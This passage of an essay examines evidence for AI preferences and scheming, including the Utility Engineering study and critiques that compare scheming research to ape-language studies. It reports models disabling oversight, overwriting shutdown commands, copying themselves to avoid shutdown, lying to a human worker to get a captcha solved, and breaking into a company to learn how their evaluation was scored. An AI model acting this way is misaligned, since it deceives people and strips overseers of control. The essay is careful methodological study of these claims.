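Researchers can also investigate what preferences language models have, or appear to have, by asking them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

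The team asked each question in both orders. A model that always answered "A" would therefore choose each outcome half the time and count as indifferent. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which represents the inconsistency of the answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, another outcome has 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the parrot about 76 per cent of the time. When one set of utilities can predict most of a model's choices, the team calls its preferences coherent.

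Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave more decisive answers and were more consistent across variations of the same comparison. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of cases, since two of the eight possible sets of answers about three outcomes are cycles. The largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent of cases. The researchers conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Some of the values they found were disturbing, including cases in which a model valued itself above humans.

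The models' answers evidently have a stable order, but a system can rank outcomes consistently without caring about anything. A program that always chose the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle. But its choices could change if someone reworded the descriptions, so the larger models' consistency across variations is evidence against such a simple rule. A more plausible alternative is that a model has learned from human writing which outcomes people tend to prefer and repeats their ranking. The team thinks its results go beyond this kind of copying, but low rates of cycles can't establish this, because a copied ranking would have just as few cycles as an original one.

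The answers are also stated preferences, like those of the shoppers who said what they would pay to save birds. A model loses nothing by choosing "A". To find out whether the choice reflects a motive, experimenters would have to see what the model does when it can act on that choice and could lose something by doing so.

Forced choices are also a poor way to find out how much scale matters to a model. A model that chooses to save 200,000 birds over 2,000 in 99 per cent of trials might choose 2,001 over 2,000 just as often, since the larger number is obvious in both cases. Neither result would show how much more the model values the larger number. Experimenters would have to test how much of something else, such as money, the model would give up for each number, and whether that amount rises in proportion. They could show the model one number per conversation, as in the bird study. A model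 that gave up the same amount for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 would be as insensitive to scope as the shoppers, even if its choices were coherent.

### Scheming and signing apes

Claims that AI systems scheme raise similar problems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The researchers define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. They take the danger seriously and think it is a reason to want better evidence.

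Research on teaching apes to sign seemed very successful at first, but the researchers were often devoted to their animals and recorded the most impressive episodes without working out how often such episodes would occur by chance. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Koko, a gorilla, learned more than a thousand signs.

The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim. When he reviewed the video recordings, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeating his demand for an orange, with no grammar. He may just have kept signing until someone gave him what he wanted. Earlier, a horse called Clever Hans had appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but he was responding to his trainer's breathing.

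Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in some of the AI studies. In one, researchers told each model that nothing mattered except its goal, then let it discover that its developers had a different goal and that it could disable their oversight. Some models disabled it. This shows that models can do so, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do without such strong encouragement.

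Public accounts of AI deception often leave out how much researchers prompted it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told audiences how GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving a captcha, a test that websites use to keep out bots. He left out that researchers had instructed the model to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. The model did make up a visual impairment to explain why it needed help.

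The same essay criticises the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton for telling an audience that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it didn't want people to shut it down. Transcripts of such an experiment show that researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a document about Anthropic's Claude 4. He also made a different kind of argument, that any sufficiently intelligent agent will realise it needs to survive to achieve the goals people give it.

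The researchers' instructions are evidence against a survival instinct but not against this second argument, because Russell's robot was also only following instructions. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, objects that people don't reason this way. If someone asks her for coffee, she doesn't first gather resources and make sure nobody can stop her. This fits Ngo's point that people usually pursue a goal only within an ordinary context. An AI system's goals may or may not have the same limit.

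The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further and argues that a system can care about surviving only if it has to maintain itself, as a living cell does. He also argues that survival must be its basic goal, not a means to some other goal. He may be right about caring, but a program could still copy itself to finish a task without caring whether it survives.

Quanta Magazine concluded in April 2026 that there is no reason to fear that AI systems will trick or destroy us to avoid shutdown unless we tell them to. But Mitchell warned that a system with access to the real world could do catastrophic harm even if it was only playing a role. In August, the AI evaluation organisation METR concluded that OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face seemed mainly to have been trying to learn how their evaluation was scored. If this is right, a system can do real damage in pursuit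 of a goal as ordinary as a test score.

### Tests for attributing a motive

One of Yudkowsky's readers was in Central Park when she unintentionally ran a good experiment on motives. She watched a yellow caterpillar crawl across a field in a straight line. When she moved it, it set off along a different line. She worked out that the two lines met at a tree about 15 feet away. When she put the caterpillar down behind the tree, it turned round, climbed the trunk and burrowed into a crevice.

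"It wants to reach the tree" predicted what the caterpillar would do when starting from a place where she had not yet seen it. An attribution that cannot predict behaviour in new situations only describes past behaviour. A claim that a language model values its own existence should predict what the model will do in a new task where it could prevent its deletion by giving something up and nobody has told it to try.

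Even a correct prediction is not enough to establish a motive if a simpler explanation makes the same prediction. The reader suspected that the caterpillar was following a chemical from the tree, and another reader pointed out that this needs only a simple mechanism. She could have tested the idea by putting the scent on a fence post. If the caterpillar climbed the post, the scent would explain its behaviour better than a desire for the tree. When a model resists being switched off, the obvious alternative explanation is its prompt. If it stops resisting when researchers remove the instruction to succeed at all costs, they have little reason to think it has a will to live.

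This explanation doesn't seem to be enough for some experiments. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which models working through maths problems sometimes overwrote a shutdown command even when researchers had explicitly told them not to. A habit of finishing tasks, learned in training, could explain this without any fear of death. Researchers could test this by telling a model to shut down after it had solved the last problem. Resistance at that point would fit a fear of death but not a habit of finishing tasks.

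Researchers can also test a model's ranking of outcomes by changing the names, the order and the story around a choice while keeping the stakes the same. If the model ranks one outcome above another only with certain wordings, the ranking is probably a response to the words. Researchers can repeat this test thousands of times with a model that doesn't remember earlier conversations.

People's answers often depend on the wording of a question too. They did so heavily in surveys that asked people to compare lives now with lives in a century, but few of us would conclude that the respondents had no concern for anyone in the future. Before a researcher denies that a model has motives because its answers change with the wording, they should check how much people's answers to the same questions would change.
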